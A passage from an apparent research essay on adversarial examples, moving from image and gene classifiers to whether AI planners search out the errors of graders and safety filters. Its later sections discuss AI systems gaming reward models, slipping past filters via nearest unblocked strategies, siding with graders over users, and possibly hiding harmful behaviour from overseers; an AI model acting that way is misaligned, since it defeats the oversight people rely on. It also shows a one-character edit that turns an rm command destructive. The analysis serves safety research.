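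Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the judges made the same wrong choice as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else, such as a different animal. In the rest, no object was clear.

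Under the error-region definition, a network that gives such a picture its new label has made no mistake. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network's errors on the other 1,902 images are real, so changed labels explain only a modest part of the gap.

The human estimate of 90.46% is less certain than it looks. It assumes people would have labelled all 7,371 other images correctly, and it implies they were right on about 64% of the images that fooled the network. They were right on only about 89% of the originals, so some of the 727 pictures were probably unclear before anyone altered them. There were only three judges, all from the research team, so the close match between this estimate and the projected ceiling could be partly luck.

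### Language models and time to think

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked several families of language models on classification tasks and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. Larger models learned more from each adversarial training example but needed more computation to do so. Attackers succeeded steadily more often as they used more computation, and in the models tested, extra computation helped them more than it helped defenders. It is unclear from these trends whether large, adversarially trained models might eventually reverse that advantage.

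Giving a model more computation when it answers looks more promising. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models work for longer before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks. The success rate fell across a range of attacks, in many cases toward zero, with important exceptions. An image classifier that answers in a single pass can't work for longer in this way, so the result doesn't fit neatly under any of the four accounts.

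### How robust is human vision?

People's apparent immunity to adversarial examples is the main evidence that a much more robust classifier is possible. Several experiments have shown that this immunity isn't complete. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that changes computed to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had very little time to look, as Bartoldson and colleagues note.

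Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither did. People chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps out of 255. This bias in a forced choice between near-identical pictures is a much smaller effect than mistaking a vase for a cat.

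The effects on people are larger when the attacked network is itself robust. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small L2 changes to detailed ImageNet photographs, designed to fool such networks, could also fool people, who might not work out the right category even with extra time. This fits the features account well, because a network that no longer relies on patterns people ignore can be fooled only through patterns people also use.

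None of these results comes close to an undefended network's fall from 95% accuracy to zero. But the two measure different things, because these attacks were all computed on a network and then shown to people, whereas a network's robust accuracy is measured with attacks computed on that same network. Networks also look much safer when the attack was computed on a different network, as Nakkiran's examples showed.

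Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that individual brains may have weaknesses of their own that stay hidden because they are hard to target, a point that Reznik and colleagues take up. Their search method needs only answers, not gradients, but it tests 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, so a person would have to judge as many as 11,000 pictures to produce one adversarial picture.

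Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can withstand most attacks designed for other classifiers, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier can be free of errors near its inputs.

### Robust networks are not reliably more human

As predicted, robust networks had smaller categories in the test on 18 networks. The further hope that their judgements would become more human has found little support. Across the 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues compared with people, the correlations between human agreement and size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. None was significant, but with so few networks the comparison could have detected only a fairly strong link.

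Of the four networks used to make the pictures, the least robust (42.2% robust accuracy) agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust (62.3%) on pictures aimed at other networks. When the pictures were aimed at the network being tested, agreement stayed near chance, even where all ten human judges had given the same answer.

A different training objective might do better. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that model what each class looks like, instead of only how to tell classes apart, predicted human choices better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No one has tested whether this holds for the boundaries between ImageNet classes.

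### What would decide between the accounts

The prediction that training matters is the best supported, since changes in data, network size and method raised the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under attack from 44% to almost 74%. But no method has yet eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy, which should be possible if the weakness is purely a training fault. That loss is expected under the features account. To test the two explanations, researchers could train each network twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially, and repeat this with ever larger networks and datasets, excluding synthetic images that closely resemble the test set. If the gap in ordinary accuracy kept shrinking toward zero, the loss would be a failure of learning. If the gap levelled off while both networks were still improving, the fragile patterns would contain information that nothing robust can replace.

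The evidence that oversized categories cause the weakness is only correlational, so the account needs to be tested by intervention. Researchers could train a network without adversarial examples, penalise it for assigning high confidence to inputs far from any photograph, and check that its categories shrank. If its accuracy under strong attacks then rose, large categories would be a cause of the weakness. If accuracy stayed near zero, the smaller categories of adversarially trained networks would more likely be a by-product of that training.

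## What counts as a small change to a plan?

The usual limits on changes to a photograph are small enough that its true label should stay the same. There is no such limit for plans, which are sequences of actions, such as lists of commands or programs. Adding one character can make a harmless plan destructive, and a plan can be completely rewritten without changing its results. Whether most plans lie close to one that a grader gets wrong therefore depends on how we measure closeness. A grader is any learned model whose score decides which plan, action or output is accepted.

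### Counting changed steps

Hamming distance, which here counts changed steps, is the easiest measure to analyse. Suppose a plan consists of n separate yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include each of n optional steps, and every combination is equally likely. A Hamming ball contains every sequence within a fixed number of changes of one central sequence. Harper showed in 1966 that, among sets of the same size, Hamming balls grow the least when sequences one change away are added. Diochnos and colleagues used this result to put an upper limit on how far a typical sequence can be from an error.

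A ball centred on the plan that answers "no" to everything contains the plans with the fewest yeses. The number of yeses in a random plan averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so a ball holding 1% of all plans consists of those whose count is at least about 2.33 standard deviations below average. Each changed step alters the count by one, so about 2.33 × √n/2 changes can bring a plan with an average count into the ball. An error region of any other shape that holds 1% of plans lies within the same distance of at least half of all plans.

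| Steps in the plan | Half of all plans have an error within about | 99% of all plans have an error within about | Average difference between two random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 changes | 10 changes | 10 steps |
| 100 | 12 changes | 23 changes | 50 steps |
| 10,000 | 116 changes | 233 changes | 5,000 steps |

The guarantee is weak for short plans. Five changes to a 20-step plan take it halfway to an unrelated plan. A more accurate grader weakens the guarantee further. There are only 1,048,576 possible plans with 20 yes-or-no steps, so a grader with an error rate of about one in a million misjudges a single plan. More than half of all plans are at least 10 changes away from that one. In a 10,000-step plan, by contrast, 116 changes affect only about 1% of the steps.

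A step in a real plan usually has more than two options, some far more common than others. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a slightly looser bound that covers this case, provided the steps are independent. The average distance to an error region of probability μ is at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2), where n is the number of steps. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 7 changes for 20 steps, 15 for 100 and 152 for 10,000.

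When a small change to a plan flips a grader's verdict, the new verdict may be correct. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, treat an image as a sequence of symbols and consider any class that holds at most half of all possible sequences. If the sequences are 100 symbols long, about 18 changes are enough to move any of 99% of the class's members out of it. Like the cube theorem, this result applies to the true labels too. So if at most half of all 100-step sequences are acceptable plans, nearly every acceptable plan is within about 18 changes of an unacceptable one, even if the grader makes no mistakes. In practice, one wrong step is often enough to ruin a plan.

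### Steps that depend on one another

Independent steps are a poor model of planning because earlier steps affect later ones. Someone who opens a file usually closes it later, and someone who books a flight will need to get to the airport. In *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008) proved that concentration still holds when each step's influence on later steps fades quickly enough.

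Their simplest case is a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. Let θ be the largest difference that the current step can make to the probabilities of the next one. It is 0 if the next step does not depend on the current one, and 1 if there are two current steps that can never lead to the same next step. Their inequality implies that the average distance from an error region of probability 1% is at most about 3.3√n/(1 − θ).

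With θ at 0.5, this bound is about 65 changes for a 100-step plan and 650 for a 10,000-step plan. With θ at 0.9, it is about 3,300 for the longer plan, but for the shorter one it exceeds the number of steps and so guarantees nothing. Kontorovich and Ramanan point out that the constants are not the best possible, so the true distances could be much smaller. But the theorem as it stands gives a useful bound only for very long plans.

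If the dependence between steps never fades, concentration can fail completely. Suppose the first step of a travel plan chooses train or plane with equal probability, and every later step follows from that choice, so train plans and plane plans have no steps in common. A grader that misjudges every train plan but no plane plan is wrong half the time, yet the nearest error to any plane plan of n steps is n changes away.

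That example also suggests a more suitable distance, the number of decisions that have to be changed. Switching from plane to train takes one decision, and the other steps then follow from it. Etesami and colleagues studied an attacker who may override a limited number of steps in a process, which continues from the new situation after each override. If a process of n steps would reach the error region on its own with probability μ, then on the order of √(n ln(1/(μδ))) overrides are enough to get there with probability at least 1 − δ. The result holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, and in one version overriding some steps counts for more than overriding others.

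Concentration therefore still holds for dependent steps if we count interventions instead of differences between finished plans. But the finished plan may look nothing like the one the process would otherwise have produced. The theorem shows that a few decisions can steer a planning process into error, not that two nearly identical plans can be classified differently.

### Four ways to compare two plans

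Suppose someone plans to free disk space on a server by deleting a folder of old data with the command `rm -r /srv/data/old`. Adding one space gives `rm -r /srv/data /old`, which tells the computer to delete the whole `/srv/data` folder and a separate folder called `/old`. Adding that one character to the 19-character command destroys all the current data.

Now suppose someone replaces the original command with a Python script that deletes each file in the old folder and then removes the empty folder. The script shares almost no text with the command, but the disk ends up in the same state.

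| Measure of closeness | One added space | Rewritten script |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the text | Very close | Far apart |
| Sameness of meaning | Close to a hasty reader, far apart to the computer | Close |
| Sameness of effects | Far apart | The same |
| Equal usefulness for freeing disk space | At least as useful | Equally useful |

If a grader's job is to reject harmful plans, a plan's effects determine its correct label. The added space changes that label from "permitted" to "forbidden", and the rewrite should not change it. A distance based on text is misleading in both cases, because it treats the added space as a small change and the rewrite as a large one.

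Similarity of meaning is a better measure, but it depends on the reader. Automatic estimates often compare averaged word vectors, and would probably rate the two commands as very similar. Usefulness for the goal is flawed for a different reason, because two plans can be equally useful and still differ in everything that is not part of the goal. A disastrous plan can even score higher. Deleting everything frees more space than deleting the old folder, so it is the better plan if free space is the only criterion.

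Sameness of effects is the hardest of the four to check, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always do the same thing. Even our simple rewrite might behave differently from the original in unusual conditions. If the old folder contained a link to another folder, `rm -r` would remove only the link, but a carelessly written script might follow it and delete the files in that other folder. Whether two plans have the same effects also depends on which consequences we count. If the rules forbid certain methods as well as certain results, two plans with the same final state can deserve different verdicts.

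The three definitions of a successful attack nearly coincide for images, but they give different results when a small edit changes the true label, as the added space does. A grader that changes its answer to "forbidden" is correct, yet it counts as fooled if we look only for changes of prediction. A grader that permits both commands looks stable but has made a serious mistake, the excessive invariance described earlier. The rewritten script has the same true label as the original, so a change of verdict there does prove an error. Graders can therefore be tested without labels, using pairs of plans known to be equivalent.

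### Adversarial examples defined by equivalence

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, built this idea into their definition. An adversarial example, in their framework, is a misclassified input x′ with

d(x, x′) ≤ γ,

where d measures how far two inputs are from being equivalent in the subject concerned. For text, d combines estimates of meaning and of how natural a sentence sounds. In genetics it can be exact.

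A gene is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which a cell reads in groups of three called codons. Each codon stands for one building block of a protein. Most building blocks have several codons, so swapping one codon for another with the same meaning changes the DNA but not the protein. Kuleshov and colleagues set d to 0 if two sequences differ only by such swaps and to infinity otherwise, and they set γ to 0.

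Researchers trained classifiers on 100,000 sequences to tell real protein-coding stretches of mouse DNA from copies in which half the letters had been randomly changed. To attack a classifier, they tried every permitted single swap, kept the few resulting sequences that misled it most, and repeated the process on those.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original sequences | Accuracy after synonymous swaps |
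|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a network that reads in order) | 94.6% | 8.9% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% | 8.0% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple linear model) | 88.5% | 8.7% |

The attack replaced 9–10% of the letters for the two neural networks and about 5% for naive Bayes. Adversarial training raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack to 33.9% without lowering its accuracy on the original sequences.

The same method worked on text. When it replaced about a tenth of the words in restaurant and shop reviews, an LSTM's accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements barely affected it. People classified the altered reviews about as well as the originals. The altered reviews also caused some errors in other models, cutting the accuracy of a word-based convolutional network from 94.2% to 85.2%.

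Kuleshov and colleagues attribute these failures to chance correlations. If a vocabulary is large, some words that have nothing to do with the label will happen to appear more often in one class of the training data. A classifier learns to use them, and an attacker can then swap neutral words for misleading synonyms. For V irrelevant words, each making up a share p of a training text D words long, the expected number that look associated with a given class is at least

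V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1).

Here γ is a threshold on the logarithm of the ratio between a word's frequencies in the two classes. With 50,000 equally common words and a million words of text, more than 600 irrelevant words would, under this formula, appear at least 65% more often in the chosen class by chance.

The explanation fits text but not the gene result. There are only 64 codons, and in a million codons of training data the same 65% imbalance would be more than 60 standard deviations from what chance would produce. Chance could matter for longer strings of codons, because there are so many of them, but there is a simpler explanation. Mice, like other species, use some codons much more often than their synonyms, and scrambling half the letters weakens this preference. Codon frequency therefore helps predict the label, but synonymous swaps can reverse the evidence it provides,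 so it is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

The classifiers could probably also have used a more reliable clue, the position of stop codons. These codons end the protein, so real coding stretches don't contain them before the end. If each letter had a 50% chance of changing to one of the other three, each codon would have about a 4% chance of becoming a stop codon, and about 87% of scrambled stretches of 50 codons would contain at least one. A rule that looked only for early stop codons would be about 93% accurate on a balanced set of such stretches, and no synonymous swap could change its output. If that calculation is roughly right, the classifiers failed because of what they learned, not because of a limit set by the data.

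Names and phrasings in a plan are the counterparts of synonymous codons. There are so many possible file, tool and variable names that some will, by chance, appear mostly in approved plans. Renaming a file throughout a plan could then change the grader's verdict without changing what the plan does.

Preprocessing can remove some differences between equivalent plans before they reach the grader. A gene classifier that first translated DNA into protein would give all synonymous sequences the same answer, though it would lose the information in codon frequency. Similarly, a grader could run each plan in an isolated copy of the system and grade the recorded effects instead of the text. The reliability of this method depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, and plans optimised against an inaccurate model of the world are a separate danger.

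### Changes that keep a program working

Malware researchers have dealt with similar restrictions for years. A malware detector usually works from a list of measurements of a program, such as which functions it calls. Changing the measurements directly is easy, but an attacker needs a working program that produces them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives three reasons why this is hard: there is no general way to get from a list of measurements back to a program, the program has to keep functioning, and a valid change to the code often alters measurements the attacker wanted to leave alone.

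*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) turns these difficulties into formal conditions. The attacker can use only the available program transformations. The changed program must still do its job, which here means passing a set of automated tests that check only a sample of its behaviour. An analyst must also find the result believable, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up before the detector runs.

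These conditions make some apparent weaknesses harmless, because a small change to a grader's internal representation of a plan may correspond to no plan that anyone could write. But an attacker can avoid this problem by editing programs directly, as *How to Train your Antivirus* recommends, instead of altering measurements of a program and translating them back into code. A planner also avoids it, since everything it proposes is already a plan.

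Discrete changes also make the search harder, because no gradient step leads directly from one valid plan to another. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) considers inputs in which each symbol has a short list of permitted replacements and an attacker can change only up to a fixed number of symbols. Finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general. With four alternatives per step, there are about 16 million ways to change exactly 5 steps of a 20-step plan, and about 2 × 10²² ways to change exactly 12 steps of a 100-step plan.

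A greedy search, which makes the most helpful change first and then the next most helpful, can still do well. If each change helps less the more changes have already been made, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. Lei and colleagues proved that this condition holds for two simplified kinds of text network. In the gene experiment, a simple greedy search cut the LSTM's accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 8.9% that the broader search achieved. The lack of gradients between plans therefore makes attacks less convenient but does little to prevent them.

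In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that changing about as many input coordinates as there are classes should be enough to make a network give any chosen answer. On handwritten digits, changes to the same 11 pixels could produce any of the ten labels. This result does not carry over to plans made of discrete steps, because the argument allows each changed coordinate to take any real value, however extreme, and a step usually has only a few options. It therefore doesn't show that changing two or three steps would be enough to flip a two-verdict grader's answer. The argument is more relevant to plans with numerical settings, such as a dose or a payment, though an extreme value there would change the plan's effects.

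### Changes that cost something

A change can also be measured by its cost to the person making it. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, represent the attacker's options as a network of points and arrows. Each point is a version of the input that could exist, and each arrow is a permitted change with a cost. The cost of an attack is the total along its route, and a classifier's robustness at a given input is the lowest cost of reaching a version it gets wrong.

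Their simplest example is a detector of automated Twitter accounts that looks at an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each step changes one of these by one, and the size of an attack is the number of steps it needs. Checking every sequence of steps quickly becomes impossible. With four options at each of 30 steps, a computer that checked a billion sequences a second could need 36 years. The standard route-finding algorithm A* avoids most of this work if it has an estimate of the number of steps remaining that is never too high. Kulynych and colleagues get that estimate by letting every value vary continuously and measuring the distance to the decision boundary. Methods that measure robustness for images can therefore help to measure it for discrete inputs.

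Assigning a size to each kind of change suits plans better than counting edits, because the sizes can reflect what matters to whoever is changing the plan. A language model can rewrite a script with almost no effort, while getting an extra password may be hard. For a system that is trying to reach a goal, the natural measure of a change is how much less useful it makes the plan. A rewrite that works just as well then has size zero, however different it looks.

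### Attackers without a starting point

All these measures compare a changed plan with an original, but an attacker may not have an original to change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018) looked for real situations that match the usual rule that an attacker is given an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. They sorted attacks by how much freedom the attacker has.

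| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that gets past face recognition and guards |
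| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Spammers design images from scratch, and malware authors have no reason to start from a random program in the detector's training set. Even the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign is doubtful, since knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

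Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes may help little when the attacker is allowed other kinds of changes. They tested a network that nobody had broken on handwritten digits under an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Its accuracy was 0% when the attacker could redraw the background freely but had to leave the digit intact. An attacker who knew nothing about the network could fool it by drawing random lines across the image, which took a median of six tries.

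The simplest attack is to submit many ordinary plans without altering any of them. If a grader is wrong about 1% of ordinary plans, someone who submits 100 unrelated plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and someone who submits 500 has a chance of over 99%. A defence that makes a grader less sensitive to small edits but less accurate on ordinary plans makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the amount of input space they fill usually doesn't matter. The inputs that a single gradient step can reach take up no volume, yet most undefended networks fail on them. The objection applies equally to plans, since a rare error is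 dangerous if a simple method leads to it.

A system that must produce a plan for a given task works under the content-constrained rule. It can use any plan that achieves the task, so a budget of changes to some original plan doesn't limit it. The important questions are whether any wrongly approved plan also achieves the task and how hard such a plan is to find.

### What to measure on real plans

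The geometric premise holds for plans only if they are long and either the dependence between steps fades or the distance counts interventions. The premise that a small distance preserves the true label fails for edits to text and must be replaced by equivalence of effects. Learned reliance on replaceable patterns requires neither premise, and the gene and text experiments found it in sequences of symbols. This reliance is the best-supported reason to expect adversarial examples for graders of plans.

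Nobody seems to have measured how close real plans lie to a grader's errors. Researchers could collect several thousand plans for a range of computing tasks, run each one in an isolated system and label it by its effects. They could then find the plans that a grader gets wrong and measure how quickly the share of plans within a given distance of an error grows as that distance increases, much as Mahloujifar and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 images. They would need separate measurements for changed steps, for interventions after which the rest of the plan is regenerated, and for rewrites with the same effects.

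Researchers could also write the same plans in coarser and finer steps without changing their content. If a smaller share of the plan had to change to cause an error when the steps were finer, the number of steps would be part of the reason errors lie so close. If that share stayed the same, and rewording a plan without changing its meaning still changed the grader's verdict, the grader's reliance on wording would be the more urgent problem.

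## Does a planner search for the errors of the classifier that judges it?

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one that best serves its goal, so it is much more likely than a person writing ordinary plans to find one that a classifier wrongly approves. How much more likely depends on the goal, how widely the planner searches, and how the system uses the classifier's output.

### Blocking one plan promotes its neighbour

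*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes, but as it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. Its programmers subtract 100 points for any event that counts as "the AI administers heroin to humans", and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. They forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by force, so it considers building a separate machine to do the job, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. After each patch, the AI may behave well until it becomes capable enough to think of new options.

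In symbols, let Uᵢ be what the AI maximises in round i, Xᵢ its best available plan, and Pᵢ the penalty that should exclude Xᵢ. The AI then maximises

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ.

Penalizing Xᵢ doesn't change what made it attractive, so a similar plan that just escapes the penalty scores nearly as high as Xᵢ did before. If heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and jokes 20, a 100-point penalty on heroin makes the AI choose cocaine rather than jokes.

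One of the argument's three preconditions is that the AI keeps searching for ways to reach the same goal after the classifier blocks a plan. A program that followed a fixed routine would not look for a substitute.

The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every plan close to the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none works almost as well, but nobody can list every chemical or trick that works like heroin.

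Finally, the AI's definitions must fail to fully capture what people value. People can't list all the good moves in chess either, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching it endlessly. However, if a bad early program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, banning that move might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.

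People underestimate the third problem because their own concepts make it look small. "Poisonous" is one word, but the molecules it covers form a very complicated region of chemical space, and a few examples or patches leave most of that region's boundary undefined. In the fourth account, the same kind of gap separates a network's categories from human ones. Here the gap is in a constraint, and pursuing its goal leads the planner toward plans that the constraint fails to cover. The nearest unblocked strategy is therefore an adversarial example whose distance from the blocked plan is measured by lost usefulness instead of changed pixels. It is still forbidden by human standards, but the classifier permits it, and it serves the planner's goal almost as well as the blocked plan.

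Arbital's evidence is that businesses often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example involving a program. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors made the swap slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

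*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes a language-model agent that asks students physics questions and was supposed to avoid praise. When the designers gave it a list of banned phrases, it praised students more. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openers and the principle that its message after a right answer must be indistinguishable from its message after a wrong one. After that, none of its 16 replies in a test designed to draw praise contained any. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the designers changed two things at once and the banned phrases may have prompted the model to use similar ones.

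Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted the mechanism in a comment on the Arbital article but doubted its importance. He thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design is hopeless for many other reasons. The article's author replied that the disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options, and predicted that even agents designed to seek human approval would end up doing so.

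### Getting past a filter and maximising a score

A planner can find a filter's errors without searching for them. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of forbidden plans, and its errors are unrelated to how useful a plan is. The planner ranks its options by usefulness, and the top 10,000 all use forbidden means. It submits them in order and carries out the first one that passes. On average this takes about 1,000 tries, and the chance that the filter stops all 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000.

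This planner does not represent the filter. Its search still leads toward the filter's errors if forbidden plans serve its goal best and it can try again after a rejection. If the most useful plans were harmless, the search would not lead toward those errors, even though the filter would still have them.

A planner that maximises a score treats every overestimate as an improvement, whatever the score is supposed to measure. Suppose one plan in a billion contains something that makes the grader wrongly return 1,000, and all other plans score at most 100. A planner that compares five random plans has a five-in-a-billion chance of finding such a plan, but one that compares ten billion is almost certain to find one and will then choose it. A planner that follows gradients or reasons about how the grader works might need far fewer tries.

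### Should an agent aim at a grader's approval?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, considers an AI with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the designers succeed in making the actor pursue high grades, a plan that gets a high grade because of the grader's errors still achieves the actor's goal. The actor is therefore looking for adversarial plans, whether or not anyone intended it to.

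Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's judgement that he is working hard. They behave alike until the second child notices that his mother rates plans slightly higher when they bring him near a gym teacher she has a crush on. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that moved her rating from 8 or 9 to ten million. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

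Turner's alternative is to give the agent values, learned influences that steer its decisions toward diamonds without making a high evaluation the goal. These influences can be imperfect. Someone who loves sweets still loves them after losing one of the many habits that make up that love. Turner limits the criticism to agents that mainly pursue the grader's output, so it doesn't cover a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun.

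Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replies that an AI must select its plans very strongly to be useful, and that strong selection magnifies any mistake in whatever does the selecting, including wrongly instilled values. For example, a child who comes to value difficult work for its own sake might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for putting pictures of diamonds in front of a camera may teach it to value pictures. To prevent this, they have to judge its plans accurately during training, which takes much the same ability as a good grader needs. Shah adds that a grader can have errors as long as the actor can't exploit them, and that the grader could examine the actor's reasoning along with the finished plan.

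Both arguments assume strong search. An agent that pursues grades keeps testing its grader for errors, even as it becomes more capable. An agent with its own values has no reason to look for ways to fool them, so Turner is right that its evaluations can remain reliable despite flaws that would make a grader useless. But Shah is right that this doesn't protect people if the agent's values are wrong.

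Turner's argument applies to a filter only if the agent pursues approval as a goal. Shah's argument applies without that condition, because it concerns an agent with slightly wrong values, and a filter would have to stop the plans such an agent ranks highest.

Training with a grader may produce an agent that pursues the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned each version on synthetic documents until it believed that its grader rewarded one behaviour while users or developers wanted another. The test needs this conflict because a model that adopts a coding style its grader prefers may have inferred that users prefer it too, as the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking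 via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

### Does a planner really search every plan?

Some people in this dispute argue that a capable agent never searches for the input that maximizes its own internal estimate of value. On their view, it plans for ordinary subgoals, such as finding a route or learning how jewellers make diamonds, so it has no particular reason to reach the inputs where that estimate is most wrong.

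Their opponents point to a common design in which a learned network scores predicted outcomes and a tree search looks for the action with the highest expected score. The search selects an action with a mistakenly high score as readily as one with a correct high score. Someone could build either side's kind of system, so the answer depends on the design.

Considering only a few plans isn't necessarily safer. Shah points out that something has to generate even two or three plans. If a model has learned to generate plans by being rewarded for high scores, much of the selection took place during training, before the final comparison.

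Turner also argues that a reflective agent would expect an implausibly good plan to be a mistake, and would avoid lines of thought likely to produce one. This resembles the usual correction for the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency of the best-looking option among many to be overrated. Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each score adds an independent error with variance v, all following bell curves. The best estimate of a plan's value is then

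score / (1 + v).

If v is the same for every plan, the correction lowers all the estimates, but the plan with the highest score still ranks first. The correction changes the choice only if the agent knows which scores are less reliable. For example, if an ordinary plan has a score of 6 and v = 1, and a strange one has a score of 10 and v = 9, their estimated values are 3 and 1, so the agent should choose the ordinary plan. If the agent wrongly assumes that v = 1 for both, it values the strange plan at 5 and chooses it instead.

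This kind of caution therefore requires a good model of where the scores are wrong, and a wide search will also find the places where that model is wrong. The agent must also care about what the score is meant to measure. An agent that pursues the score itself has no reason to correct the score's errors. Neither does a planner whose goal conflicts with a filter, because it doesn't regard a wrongful approval as a mistake.

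### Can updates keep a grader ahead?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI extends the worry to many current alignment methods. Most of these methods use helper models to train or check a main system. A common helper is the reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and supplies the training signal. FAR.AI expects main systems to exploit such helpers, and rates the risk by a system's ability and incentive to do so.

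| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and other forms of assisted oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then improvement by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only test the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

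These ratings are subjective, but they help distinguish using a classifier as a filter from using it as a score. An auditing tool gives the main system no training signal, so the system can't improve its attack by trial and error. FAR.AI warns that some optimization pressure remains when developers use the tool to decide whether to stop or adjust a training run. If developers keep changing the system until it passes, their changes in effect supply that trial and error.

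Critics answer that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every attack if people keep correcting it. When the main system produces outputs that the reward model scores too highly, those outputs appear in the next batch that people rate, and retraining lowers their scores. The reward model needs to be accurate only on what the current system produces, and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model limits how much the system can change between corrections. On this view, poor robustness mainly increases the number of human ratings required.

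Defenders of FAR.AI's position reply that the number of corrections could become enormous if almost every exploit needs its own. A system might also learn harmful behaviour from an error before anyone notices, and later training might teach it to hide that behaviour instead of stopping it. One proposed safeguard is to return the system to its previous checkpoint after each correction and retrain it with the improved reward model.

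*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives each side some support. In a controlled benchmark, exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining, but performance gains also shrank. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the system could improve. Systems that started rounds in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, which suggests that it matters whether a system keeps what it learned from a faulty reward model.

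Updating the classifier works if people recognise its errors and can tolerate them happening. It suits a score used over many rounds of training on harmless tasks, but not a filter that guards an irreversible action, because a later update cannot undo an action that the filter wrongly allowed.

### Permitting only familiar plans

Designers can list permitted plans instead of forbidden ones, so that an omission only blocks a useful plan rather than letting a harmful one through. Turner accepts that a literal list of approved plans leaves a planner nothing to exploit, but such a list can't include good plans that nobody has thought of.

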